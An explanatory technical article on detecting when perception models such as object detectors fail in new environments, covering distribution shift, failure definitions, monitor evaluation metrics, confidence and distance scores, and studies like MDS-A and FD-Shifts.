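# Detecting when perception models fail in new environments: monitors, error rules and self-assessment

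## What a perception monitor does and why new environments need one

A perception model is trained to turn sensor data into a description of what is there. It may give a photograph a single label, draw boxes around the cars in a video frame, or mark which pixels of an aerial image show road. Such models learn from examples that people have labelled and work best on similar data, but users often need them in different settings. Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, give two cases: rescuers who survey a disaster area with a model trained on a similar region, and an aid organisation in a remote place that no training data cover. Both are novel environments, meaning places or conditions from which no labelled training data were available.

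A perception model can fail in a new environment without any visible sign. Ordinary software often crashes when it fails, and engineers have long written run-time monitors that check for such events against a set of rules. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* that predicting a learned model's mistakes is a different task. A box drawn around a car that does not exist has the same format as a box around a real one, and the program that drew it has run as intended. Such mistakes can cause physical harm. One of the motivating cases in *Metacognitive AI* (Wei, Shakarian and colleagues, 2024) is a robot in South Korea that mistook a man for a box and crushed him to death.

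A perception monitor is a second process that runs alongside a perception model, estimates how reliable the model's outputs are, and raises an alarm when reliability is too low. The alarm triggers a fallback in which the system abstains, slows down, stops or hands over to a person. A monitor may use the sensor data, the model's internal activity, the model's outputs, or all of these. Monitoring is difficult mostly because the new data is unlabelled, so the monitor can't check the model's outputs against the right answers.

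### Boxes, scores and two kinds of mistake

For each image, an object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. To grade the list, a tester compares it with boxes that people drew around the real objects. A reported box counts as right if it has the right label and overlaps the real object's box closely enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union:

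IoU = area that both boxes share ÷ area that the two boxes cover together

What counts as a detection failure depends partly on a threshold chosen before the test. If a predicted box and the true box are both 10 by 10 pixels, but one is shifted two pixels sideways, they share 80 square pixels and together cover 120, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.67. Most testers require 0.5, so the prediction passes. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.7, because its detector has to locate the runway accurately for a landing aircraft. Under that threshold, the same box counts as a false detection and the runway as missed.

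Now suppose an image holds ten real objects and the detector reports eight boxes, six of which match. Two reports are false detections and four objects are misses. Then:

- Precision, the share of reports that are right, is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75.
- Recall, the share of real objects that the detector reports correctly, is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60.
- F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67.

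The harmonic mean is low when either precision or recall is low. If a scene had ten objects and a detector reported only the box it was most confident in, correctly, it would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18.

A detector reports only the boxes whose confidence scores exceed a threshold. Raising the threshold discards doubtful boxes, which usually improves precision but can only lower recall or leave it unchanged. The best threshold depends on conditions. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) ran one fixed person detector on images with 17 kinds of artificial degradation, such as blur, noise and weather effects. F1 was highest at a threshold of about 0.27 on images close to the originals and about 0.05 on pixelated ones. An operator who had tuned the threshold on clean images would therefore discard many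 detections worth keeping on pixelated ones, and could not detect the problem from the scores alone.

Misses are harder to monitor than false detections because a false detection leaves a box to inspect. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring lidar-based detectors, notes that a miss may leave no candidate box. The monitor then has no confidence score to check.

### Shift without failure, and failure without shift

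Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can take several forms for a detector trained on summer drone images of a city, where *x* is an image and *y* is the correct answer. Snow changes the distribution of *x* but not the correct answer for a given *x*, since a car is still a car. This is called covariate shift. During a marathon, each class looks the same as before, but pedestrians far outnumber vehicles, so the distribution of *y* (the class frequencies) changes. If the river floods and boats appear in the streets, a detector with no boat class cannot label them correctly. Sensor degradation, such as a scratched lens, alters every image even though the city hasn't changed. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) classifies both sensor faults and weather as covariate shift.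 This is formally correct, but unlike the weather, some sensor faults can be fixed by an operator, for example by cleaning the lens.

Larger and more specialised models have not solved the problem. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) cites recent benchmarks suggesting that even foundation models built for a particular domain handle some distribution shifts better than others.

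An obvious plan is to build a monitor that detects shift and to leave it at that. Much research has done so under the name out-of-distribution detection. Guérin and colleagues explain why it falls short. They define the scope of a model *f* as the set of inputs on which it is correct,

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) },

where Ω(x) is the true answer. The inputs that resemble the training data form another set. The two overlap without coinciding, which leaves four cases:

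| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The input resembles the training data** | Normal operation: a car in summer light, reported as a vehicle | In-distribution error: a car in summer light, missed |
| **The input differs from the training data** | Generalisation: a car in the first snow, still reported as a vehicle | Failure under shift: a car in the first snow, labelled as vegetation |

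A shift detector tells the rows apart. A monitor has to tell the columns apart.

Guérin and colleagues used image classifiers to test how much this matters in practice. First, they brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier got 93.7% of the originals right, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. If a monitor flagged every image at factor 2, about four in five alarms would be false, and if it flagged none of the originals, it would miss about six errors per hundred images. It is also unclear at which factor an image becomes "different". They then simulated a perfect shift detector, which always distinguishes familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, across 54 combinations of dataset and network. Even when the unfamiliar inputs belonged to unseen classes, the case most favourable to such a detector, it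 missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most experiments, because those errors occurred on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images had been altered or manipulated by an attacker.

The runway detector shows the opposite problem. On its ordinary test images it had a precision of 0.869 and a recall of 0.781, and it made at least one mistake on about 20% of them. When Dario and colleagues added heavy artificial fog, the share of images with a mistake rose to 29%, yet a monitor that checked only general image properties such as brightness and saturation rejected about 95% of the images. The detector had been right on seven in ten of those. Dario and colleagues defend the high rejection rate as a precaution that is acceptable because such corruptions are rare in practice. That is reasonable for an aircraft that mostly flies in the conditions its detector was trained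 for, but not for one in a new environment, where nearly every image is unusual and the monitor would raise alarms constantly.

Researchers disagree about how much of the older work is still useful after this criticism. Guérin and colleagues think most of it is, since the same methods can serve as failure detectors if testers grade them on the model's errors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) is much more pessimistic. It argues that a model trained only on familiar data should not be expected to hold the information needed to recognise unfamiliar data, so no adjustment of the scoring will help. It predicts that the methods will fail on familiar inputs that are ambiguous and on unfamiliar inputs that the model confidently mislabels. Becker and colleagues give another reason for caution. In their tests, knowing which family a degradation belonged to was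 almost no help in predicting which other degradations would affect the detector in a similar way.

### Metacognition and its cues

Psychologists have studied a related problem in people under the name metacognition, which means assessing one's own thinking (monitoring) and using that assessment to change what one does (control). The developmental psychologist John Flavell introduced the idea in the 1970s, and the review *Functional Cognitive Disorders (FCD)* gives his early description of it as "active monitoring and consequent regulation" of cognitive processes. Nelson and Narens (1990) turned this into a model with two levels. The object level perceives, remembers and reasons, while the meta level keeps a running model of the object level. Monitoring carries information from the object level up to the meta level, and control carries it back down. A student is monitoring when she senses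 that she hasn't absorbed a page, and exercising control when she rereads it.

People seldom check their answers directly. They rely on cues, which are easily available signs that an answer may be right or wrong. One well-studied cue is the feeling of rightness, the sense that a first answer is correct. It tends to be stronger when the answer comes quickly, and it discourages further thought. Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023), in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, tested whether the speed of giving the response produces this effect. In two experiments, they varied how long that step took and found no influence on the feeling or on the amount of reflection. The speed at which the answer comes to mind is the more likely source. Answers that come easily are often correct, but in hurried reasoning that ease creates an illusion of correctness,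 according to *Metacognition* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. A detector's high score on a wrong label misleads in much the same way.

For machines, Wei and colleagues describe the arrangement with a main function *f*, an assessing function *g* and an alternative *h*. The system returns f(x) if *g*'s assessment is positive and h(x) otherwise. The perception model is *f*, the monitor is *g*, and the fallback is *h*.

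*Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) surveys the machine cues that *g* should look at and sorts them into four groups. An error-predicting model learns where the primary model goes wrong, usually from the same training data. Shakarian includes uncertainty estimates in this group. Alternative models perform the same task as the primary model, and their disagreement with it serves as the warning. In one system, the developers trained many auxiliary networks and then learned rules for which of them had to disagree before the primary model's answer became suspect. Critique models, now common with large language models, return written comments that can guide a revision. Consistency checks test whether outputs meet requirements, such as that a pedestrian's box and a vehicle's box should not overlap. People can write these requirements, or a program can learn them from the training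 labels.

Knowing that a label is wrong does not reveal the right one, and Shakarian cites a theorem that even very accurate error detection may not improve a classifier's overall accuracy. Conversely, a system that turns written problems into equations solved 87.7% of them even though fewer than half of its error cues were justified (a precision of 0.488), because a cue only passed the problem to a more powerful model.

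Researchers disagree about whether the psychological vocabulary adds anything to existing engineering. According to the announcement of *METACOG-26* (2026), a November symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), metacognition "goes beyond" out-of-distribution detection and uncertainty quantification. Besides spotting possible errors, it is meant to cover security, use of computing resources and power, explanation and corrective action in one framework. In *Position*, Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026) raise the objection, against their own proposal, that AI already has all this under other names. They mainly have resource monitoring in mind, and they reply that the existing methods are promising but that each solves an isolated problem and no theory unites them.

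That reply grants most of the factual part of the objection. What remains is a plan for unification, of which Chuprov and colleagues give a formal sketch: a controller picks a way *c* of processing each input so as to minimise

loss(x, c) + α · cost(c),

plus a charge for the overhead of the controller itself. An out-of-distribution score has no term for what it costs to act on it, and neither does an uncertainty estimate, so here the framework really does contain something they lack. But it sits on the control side, and Shakarian, who is a co-author of the position paper and an organiser of the symposium, writes that there is very little work on control so far. For finding errors in perception, metacognition is at present mainly a way of organising known methods and of asking what should happen after the alarm. Nor is the meta level exempt from error. Chuprov and colleagues note that a model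 trained to give cues makes mistakes of its own, as human metacognition does.

### A test case: six detectors in mixed weather

A simulated dataset called MDS-A (Multiple Distribution Shift – Aerial) measures the problem. Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) built it for *Multiple Distribution Shift* by flying a virtual drone over a city in AirSim, an open-source simulator, and taking pictures straight down from random positions. They could set the strength of rain, snow, fog, dust and falling maple leaves separately. Five training sets have one strong effect each, with the others kept low, and a sixth has no weather effects. Each set contains 1,000 images and between 11,000 and 13,400 labelled boxes in four classes: pedestrians, vehicles, nature and construction. Ngu and colleagues trained a separate detector on each set, all with the same architecture.

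They tested each detector on 100 new images of its own weather, and then on three mixed sets of 1,000 images in which several effects can be strong at once. The F1 scores were:

| Detector trained on | Familiar weather | Mixed set 1 | Mixed set 2 | Mixed set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weather | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Snow | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Dust | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
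| Maple leaves | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Rain | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Fog | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Even in the familiar column, recall ranges from only 0.62 to 0.70, so these detectors miss about a third of the objects. On the second mixed set, the detector trained without weather had a precision of 0.16 and a recall of 0.14, so 84 of every 100 boxes it reported were wrong and it missed 86 of every 100 real objects.

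Ngu and colleagues also compared the training images with the mixed ones using the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of visual difference between two sets of images. They single out the fog images as especially distant, with a score of 73.3. The fog detector still beat the no-weather detector on all three mixed sets, by a wide margin on the first two.

The city and the four classes never change in this dataset, so it tests changed inputs but not unseen classes. Leiva, Ngu and colleagues extended it to 15 mixed-weather test sets. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ran six newer detectors on those sets, again one for each training condition.

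The scores also show the limits of monitors that only discard predictions. Ngu and colleagues tried this approach with error detection rules, which are logical rules that mark a model's prediction of a given class as suspect when a cue holds. If such a monitor removed every false detection by the maple-leaf detector on the second mixed set, and nothing else, precision would rise from 0.45 to 1. Recall would stay at 0.25, because deleting boxes recovers no missed objects, so F1 would reach only 0.40.

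## Defining failure and planning the monitor's test

A monitor on a survey drone could sound an alarm when snow starts to fall, when the detector misses a car, or only when the detector misses a person below the drone as it comes in to land. A monitor that does one of these jobs well may do another badly. Developers therefore need to decide what counts as a failure, and how they will test the monitor, before choosing a method.

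### Unusual inputs or wrong outputs

Guérin and colleagues argue that the alarm should flag wrong outputs. They call this out-of-model-scope detection, because the perfect monitor flags exactly the inputs outside the model's scope, the set D_f defined above. They support this with experiments on a perfect shift detector and an argument about definitions. Nobody can say exactly where a training distribution ends, and images have so many dimensions that even ordinary test images lie outside the range the training images span. Human judgments of which images are unusual don't settle the matter, since a picture that puzzles a person may be easy for a network. But anyone with the model and labelled data can check whether an output is right. The result applies only to that model, so a retrained detector needs a new test of its monitor.

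The target also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, including Outside-the-Box, which flags internal activity outside the ranges seen in training. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of the classifiers' errors but did not stand out when they graded the monitors on spotting unusual inputs.

Input checks are still useful. Dario and colleagues tried three monitors on their runway detector. A domain check compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach path specified for the system. An image check used brightness and three similar properties, and a feature check tested for unusual values in the detector's last layer. On ordinary test images, each caught between 20% and 23% of the images with a mistake. The feature check wrongly rejected 7% of all images, compared with 15% or 16% for the others. The three caught partly different mistakes,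 so together they caught 48% of the images with a mistake, but they also wrongly rejected 31% of all images.

Strong image noise reversed the ranking. The detector was wrong on 82% of the images, and the feature check caught only 6% of these mistakes, probably because the noise had corrupted the features it relied on. The image check caught them all by rejecting every image, which was more sensible here than in fog because most of the images were wrongly processed. Under one level of frosted-glass blur, however, the image check caught only 16% of the mistakes.

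Another advantage of simple input rules is that engineers can estimate their effect. According to *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), a developer can measure the false-alarm rate of a general detector of unusual inputs but not its absolute catch rate, because nobody has a representative sample of everything a system was not built for. A developer can, however, estimate the catch rate of a position check. If driving outside Germany made up half of all out-of-scope use, and the check caught 99% of it, the check would catch 49.5% of all out-of-scope use.

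These two positions are compatible, because Guérin and colleagues address how to grade a monitor, while Dario and colleagues address what it should look at. An input check belongs in the system if it catches the model's errors and its drawbacks are acceptable. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" differently, to describe an input for which the model's internal activity lacks the features that its prediction depends on.

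### Errors that matter to the vehicle

Some errors are harmless, such as missing a car behind a crash barrier, but missing a car in the lane ahead may cause a collision. The simplest way to reflect this is to count only certain errors as failures. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) labels an image unsafe if the detector misses any person in it, and ignores every other class.

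Counting an image as a failure whenever the detector misses an object can make almost every crowded scene a failure. The weather detectors in the previous section were tested on images with about 12 objects each, and they miss about a third of those objects even in familiar weather. If the misses were independent, fewer than one image in a hundred would have no misses, and a monitor that rejected every image would almost always be right. For such detectors, it is better to define failure per object than per image.

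Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, ask instead whether an error makes the vehicle's current plan riskier. A fault detector first reports, say, that the camera has missed an obstacle that the radar picks up. Another program builds an alternative scene with the obstacle in it. A trajectory predictor then plays both scenes forward many times and gives each run a risk cost, based for example on distance and relative speed. If A is the cost in the scene as perceived and B the cost in the alternative, the risk of the failure is

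R = Pr(B > θ | A ≤ θ),

where θ is the cost that A stays below with a chosen probability *p*, such as 0.99. The system raises an alarm when it is confident that R exceeds 0.9. Because θ depends on the scene, a car that cuts in sharply, and that the system perceives correctly, raises the risk in both scenes. A trivial error elsewhere then doesn't set off the alarm.

Antonante and colleagues tested this on 100 hand-designed driving scenarios in a simulator, each with at least one perception failure. Only 24 ended in a collision, so an alarm at every failure would have been unnecessary in the other 76. Their alarm sounded before 22 of the 24 collisions, on average 4.72 seconds before impact, and in five scenarios without a collision. A more cautious method, which assumes that all road users steer towards a collision, warned of 23 of the 24, but only about a quarter of its alarms were justified.

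The test left out the hardest step. It assumed that something else had already found the failure, and it built the alternative scene by adding a little noise to the true one. The method's formal guarantee also gives no useful bound at the best-scoring setting, *p* = 0.99, so only the experiment supports that result. The guarantee relies on a sampling margin, √(ln(2/α) / 2n), which is about 0.039 for the 1,000 samples and 90% confidence used. Adding this margin to *p* gives more than 1, which reduces the guaranteed lower limit on R to zero.

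For most developers, the best starting point is to define failure as a wrong output on the classes that matter. A plan-based definition needs a planner and a simulator, and what counts as a failure changes whenever the planner does.

### Where examples of failure come from

Developers need examples of failure to test a monitor, and often to tune it. The model's training set supplies too few. One of Guérin and colleagues' classifiers got only 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, or 0.25%, against 6.3% of its test images. The training errors are also too easy to detect, because most appear as outliers on a two-dimensional map of the classifier's features, far from the tight clusters of correctly classified images. A monitor tuned on them would learn to detect unusual images, with few examples of mistakes on images that look normal. Guérin and colleagues recommend removing the misclassified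 training images when a monitor learns from examples of normal operation. Doing so raised the average catch rate of a simple Outside-the-Box monitor from 0.75 to 0.77 and left its alarm precision at 0.68.

Held-out data, labelled images the model did not train on, yield more errors and more typical ones. But these images usually come from the same places as the training data, so they lack the failures that a new environment causes.

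Simulated degradation can supply some of those. The Natural Robustness Toolkit, or NRTK (2026), is an open-source package, funded by a US government office, that alters existing images to simulate a different lens, sensor or atmosphere. In *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, RichardWebster and Veenhuis used it to add haze to a drone photograph in 30 steps and tracked mean average precision, a summary of precision across levels of recall. The score fell almost steadily and reached zero at a haze factor of about 2.5, and small objects were lost first. Water droplets on the lens had a less regular effect, because their position mattered as much as their number.

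The example used a single image and took the detector's own output on the clean version as the right answer. This method shows how quickly performance declines, but it can't reveal objects the detector missed in the clean version. A monitor's test needs true labels. It also needs some images of real bad weather for comparison, since a monitor may learn to recognise the simulator's haze.

Developers can also search for failures. Shakarian cites work that uses reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, to map where a vision model fails. A search can find rare failures quickly. Because it selects for failures, its results are useful for training a monitor but can't be used to estimate how often failures happen.

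RichardWebster and Veenhuis call field data the gold standard but say it is expensive. If the team labels only the frames that the monitor flagged, it will learn how many alarms were false but not which failures the monitor missed. The team also needs to label a random sample of unflagged frames.

### Measuring a monitor

A monitor that accepts or rejects each output produces four counts: failures caught, failures missed, false alarms, and correct outputs accepted. These counts give two rates.

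- Catch rate = failures caught ÷ all failures.
- False-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ all correct outputs.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022), by the same four researchers who made the case for out-of-model-scope detection, proposes three further measures. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful work lost. In the simplest version, which treats every failure as equally hazardous, these are the numbers of failures caught, failures missed and false alarms, each divided by the total number of outputs. For the three runway monitors together, they are 0.097, 0.105 and 0.311, which means that the monitors catch 48% of failures and raise false alarms on 39% of correct outputs.

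In the full version, testers compare what happens to the whole system with and without the monitor. Guerin and colleagues, for example, simulated a car that brakes for a pedestrian who steps out between parked vehicles, and gave it a monitor that triggered the brakes whenever the image lost contrast or boxes appeared implausibly. Frame by frame, the monitor had a catch rate of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 9%. Over whole drives, it prevented only half of the accidents. It also cut the car's driving time by 80%, because a single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

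False alarms can also reduce safety. In Guerin and colleagues' third example, a drone must make an emergency landing and uses a monitor to check candidate landing zones. If the monitor rejects the good zones, the drone opens its parachute wherever it is.

Most monitors output a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the score's performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen correct output, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Many papers also report the false-alarm rate at the single threshold that catches 95% of failures. Neither measure shows whether the warning comes early enough. For robots, *Progress Probes P²* (2026) also reports what fraction of an attempt has passed when the monitor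 first detects a failure.

### A good AUROC with a poor alarm

Suppose a test contains 100 failures and 1,000 correct outputs. Ninety of the failures score higher than every correct output. The other ten are confident mistakes, with scores spread evenly among those of the correct outputs. A random failure then outranks a random correct output with probability

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95,

so the AUROC is an impressive 0.95. An operator who is content to catch 90 failures gets no false alarms. One who needs 95 must lower the threshold far enough to include five of the confident mistakes, and the monitor then flags about half of all correct outputs.

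Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, studied a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced its successes from 57 to 17 in 100 simulated attempts. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to recognise the steps just before a failure, and it reached an AUROC of 0.972. They set the warning threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from undisturbed runs. The monitor still issued 3.32 separate warnings per undisturbed run, although warnings were active for only 2.63% of the steps.

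Some of those warnings may have been justified, since 43 of the 100 undisturbed attempts in the main experiment also failed. But a robot that interrupts itself three times per task is hard to use. The AUROC did not reflect this problem, partly because it covered only failed runs with the rectangle in place, comparing their last steps with their earlier ones.

### Holding out whole environments

Mahato and Ren also note that the training and test runs behind the 0.972 AUROC shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the classifier may have recognised familiar situations. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering it, AUROC fell to 0.689.

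A random split of images has the same weakness, because images of the same place resemble each other. Dario and colleagues therefore split their data by runway, using 22 runways for training, five for validation and 79 others for the test.

Suppose a drone operator has labelled images from ten towns. A sound plan would be to train the detector on five towns, then use two more to train the monitor on the detector's errors and set the alarm threshold. She would then freeze the detector, monitor and threshold and test on the last three towns. All the images from one town would stay in one group, and she would report each test town separately, since a good average can hide a town where the monitor fails.

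The conditions she holds out determine which claims she can make. The mixed-weather sets all come from one simulated city, so they can support claims about new weather but not about new places. The held-out conditions must also cause some failures. Mahato and Ren tried a colour change that caused none in 100 runs, so they could not report an AUROC.

Freezing the threshold matters because a threshold set on familiar data often fails on new data. Zimmermann and colleagues set theirs for a 5% false-alarm rate on familiar photographs and applied it unchanged to six new kinds of image. On a familiar test set, the detector found 64.3% of the people in all images and 84.5% of those in the images that the monitor accepted. Among accepted images in the new domains, it found 71.4% in bad weather, 19.3% in cartoons and 34.2% on average. These numbers reflect the detector's weakness as well as the monitor's,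 but the monitor was supposed to reject images in which the detector missed people. The threshold may have been wrong even for familiar images, because Zimmermann and colleagues set it on images from the detector's own training set.

### How many failures are enough

Suppose a monitor catches all *n* failures in a test. If it really lets through a share *q* of failures, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest *q* that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

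q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For *n* = 300 this gives 0.99%. So if the monitor catches all of 300 independent failures, the result supports the claim that it misses less than about 1% of failures. Supporting the same claim takes about 473 failures if the monitor misses one, and about 628 if it misses two.

The number of labelled images needed depends on how often the model fails. The runway detector fails on about 20% of its ordinary test images, so 1,500 images would yield 300 failures. For a detector that fails on one image in a thousand, it would take 300,000 images to yield as many.

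Published tests are often much smaller. In the braking simulation, a 15% accident rate over 53 runs means eight accidents, of which the monitor prevented four. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 16% to 84%. Antonante and colleagues' alarm missed two of 24 collisions. Even if we treat their hand-designed scenarios as a random sample, that result is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 1% to 27%.

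The formula also requires the failures to be independent, and consecutive video frames are not. If a detector misses one pedestrian for ten seconds in video recorded at 30 frames per second, the result is 300 frames with a failure. All of them show the same person in the same light, so a monitor that flags one will probably flag the rest. The 300 frames are therefore close to a single trial, and for *n* = 1 the formula allows *q* to be as high as 95%.

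Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size,

n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of frames per clip and ρ is the correlation between the monitor's results on frames of the same clip. With ten clips of 30 frames and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 frames count as about 19, and a perfect score supports only a limit of about 14%. A tester can avoid much of the problem by counting each continuous failure as one event. Mahato and Ren recommend keeping whole episodes in one part of the data and resampling whole episodes to calculate confidence intervals.

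By the same reasoning, each town counts as one independent sample for a claim about new towns, however many failures it contains. If the drone operator's monitor passes in all three of her test towns, it could still fail in up to 63% of similar towns, according to the formula.

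## Reading reliability from the model's own outputs and features

The monitors that add the least computation use numbers that the perception model already produces. In an image classifier, the last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the layer before it produces a longer list of numbers, called features, that describe the image. A monitor can measure how clearly one class scores above the rest, how large the logits are, how far the features lie from those of the training images, or whether slightly different versions of the network give the same answer. None of these measurements requires labels from the new environment. But each can miss a confident error, and when an object detector misses an object, most of them can't be applied because there is no detection to measure.

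### Confidence, calibration and energy

The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into positive numbers that sum to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) ÷ (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The usual confidence score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the highest probability a classifier assigns to any of its classes. If a classifier gives a drone image the logits 6 for vehicle, 2 for pedestrian, and 1 each for nature and construction, the score is 0.97, for vehicle. The score takes almost no computing time, but it only measures how strongly the classifier favors one known class over the others. An image of a boat can also score 0.97 if the boat's features resemble a car's.

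Calibration means that scores match observed frequencies, so 80% of the outputs with a score of 0.8 are right. The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a constant T, which developers choose using held-out labelled images. With T = 2, the 0.97 above becomes 0.77, and the predicted label stays the same. This corrects overconfidence on images like those used to choose T. In snow, outputs with a score of 0.77 might be right only half the time, and developers can't choose a new T without labelled images from the snow.

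A well-calibrated score can still be useless for detecting errors. If a model gives every image a score of 0.7 and is right on 70% of them, its calibration is perfect, but no threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats calibrating scores and ranking outputs as separate tasks.

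They also found that rounding can spoil the ranking. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the softmax value rounds to exactly 1 once the top logit leads by about 17, so the monitor can't rank the most confident outputs. On CIFAR-10, this rounding affected 82% of the outputs of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.859 to 0.949. Some published methods may have outperformed softmax on such networks only because the softmax values were rounded.

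Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If all four logits in the example fall by 3, vehicle still gets 0.97, although the evidence for every class is weaker. The energy score keeps the overall level:

E(x) = −T ln(exp(z₁ ÷ T) + … + exp(z_K ÷ T)).

With T = 1, the energy is −6.03 for the original logits and −3.03 for the lower ones, and the higher value indicates the more unusual image. A simpler variant uses only the largest logit. Both take about as little compute as softmax, and both fail on the boat if its logits match a car's. *CORE* (2026) explains that this happens because logits are weighted sums of the features, so changing the features without changing those sums has no effect on any score computed from logits. With 512 features and four classes, the features can vary in at least 508 independent directions without changing any logit.

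### Distance from the training features

Distance scores use the features directly. For the Mahalanobis distance, a developer calculates the mean μ_c of each class's training features and their covariance Σ, which describes how widely the features vary and how they vary together. The score of a new image with features e(x) is the smallest squared distance to any class:

d(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

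Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training images vary little. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, an image two units from the mean along the first has a squared distance of (2 ÷ 2)² = 1, while an image two units away along the second has a squared distance of (2 ÷ 0.5)² = 16. Nearest-neighbour scoring instead measures the distance to the *k*-th closest training image, without assuming that a class has a particular shape.

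The Mahalanobis calculation is quick once the means and covariance are known, but nearest-neighbour scoring has to store the training features and search them for every input. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lists nearest-neighbour scoring among the methods that can multiply the time per image by orders of magnitude.

Distance scores fail when the features lack the relevant information. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Li, Lu and colleagues, describes a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its training didn't require it to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two largely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. According to *CORE*, covariance estimates also degenerate when features are high-dimensional, and a few training images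 become the nearest neighbours of very many others, so unfamiliar images can look close to the training data. Scaling the features to unit length helps the Mahalanobis score, as *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) notes in its review of recent methods, but it can't add information that the network never learned.

### Disagreement between versions of the network

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. The networks should agree where the training data determine the answer and may differ elsewhere. Dropout gets a similar effect from a single network by switching off a random part of it on each pass, so repeated passes over one image give slightly different predictions.

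Entropy measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the classes. For a group of predictions it splits into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement.

Two networks that must choose between vehicle and pedestrian might both give each class a probability of 0.5 because the image is ambiguous. The average prediction then has an entropy of 1 bit, and the disagreement is zero. If one network instead gives vehicle a probability of 1 and the other gives pedestrian a probability of 1, the average prediction and its entropy are the same, but the entropy now comes entirely from disagreement. Total entropy can't distinguish these cases, which supports a warning in the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) that it can be a poor sign of novelty. If both networks give a boat a probability of 0.99 for vehicle,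 the entropy is only 0.08 bits and the disagreement is zero, so the monitor raises no alarm.

These methods may need more computation than a drone's onboard computer can manage. An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the computing time and memory of one, and Jaeger and colleagues used 50 dropout passes per image.

### FD-Shifts: testing the scores on real errors

Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark called FD-Shifts to compare such scores by how well they find a classifier's errors. It uses six image collections and covers ordinary test images, image corruptions, new variants of known classes, and unseen classes. The tester calculates the error rate among the images that the monitor accepts at each threshold, then averages these rates, so a lower result is better.

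This measure also improves when the classifier is more accurate, which matters because some methods change the classifier itself. On CIFAR-100, the trained error predictor ConfidNet ranked errors better than dropout did. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and the mean error rate among accepted images was lower with dropout (6.7%) than with ConfidNet (7.3%).

The mean error rates for a vision transformer included the following, in percent:

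| Test images | Softmax | Largest logit | Softmax averaged over dropout passes | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, familiar hospitals | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.12 |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 6.3 | 6.1 | 30.4 | 9.5 |
| Wildlife cameras, new sites | 7.1 | 8.8 | 14.5 | 17.0 |
| Wildlife cameras, unseen species | 26.7 | 27.1 | 16.3 | 36.0 |
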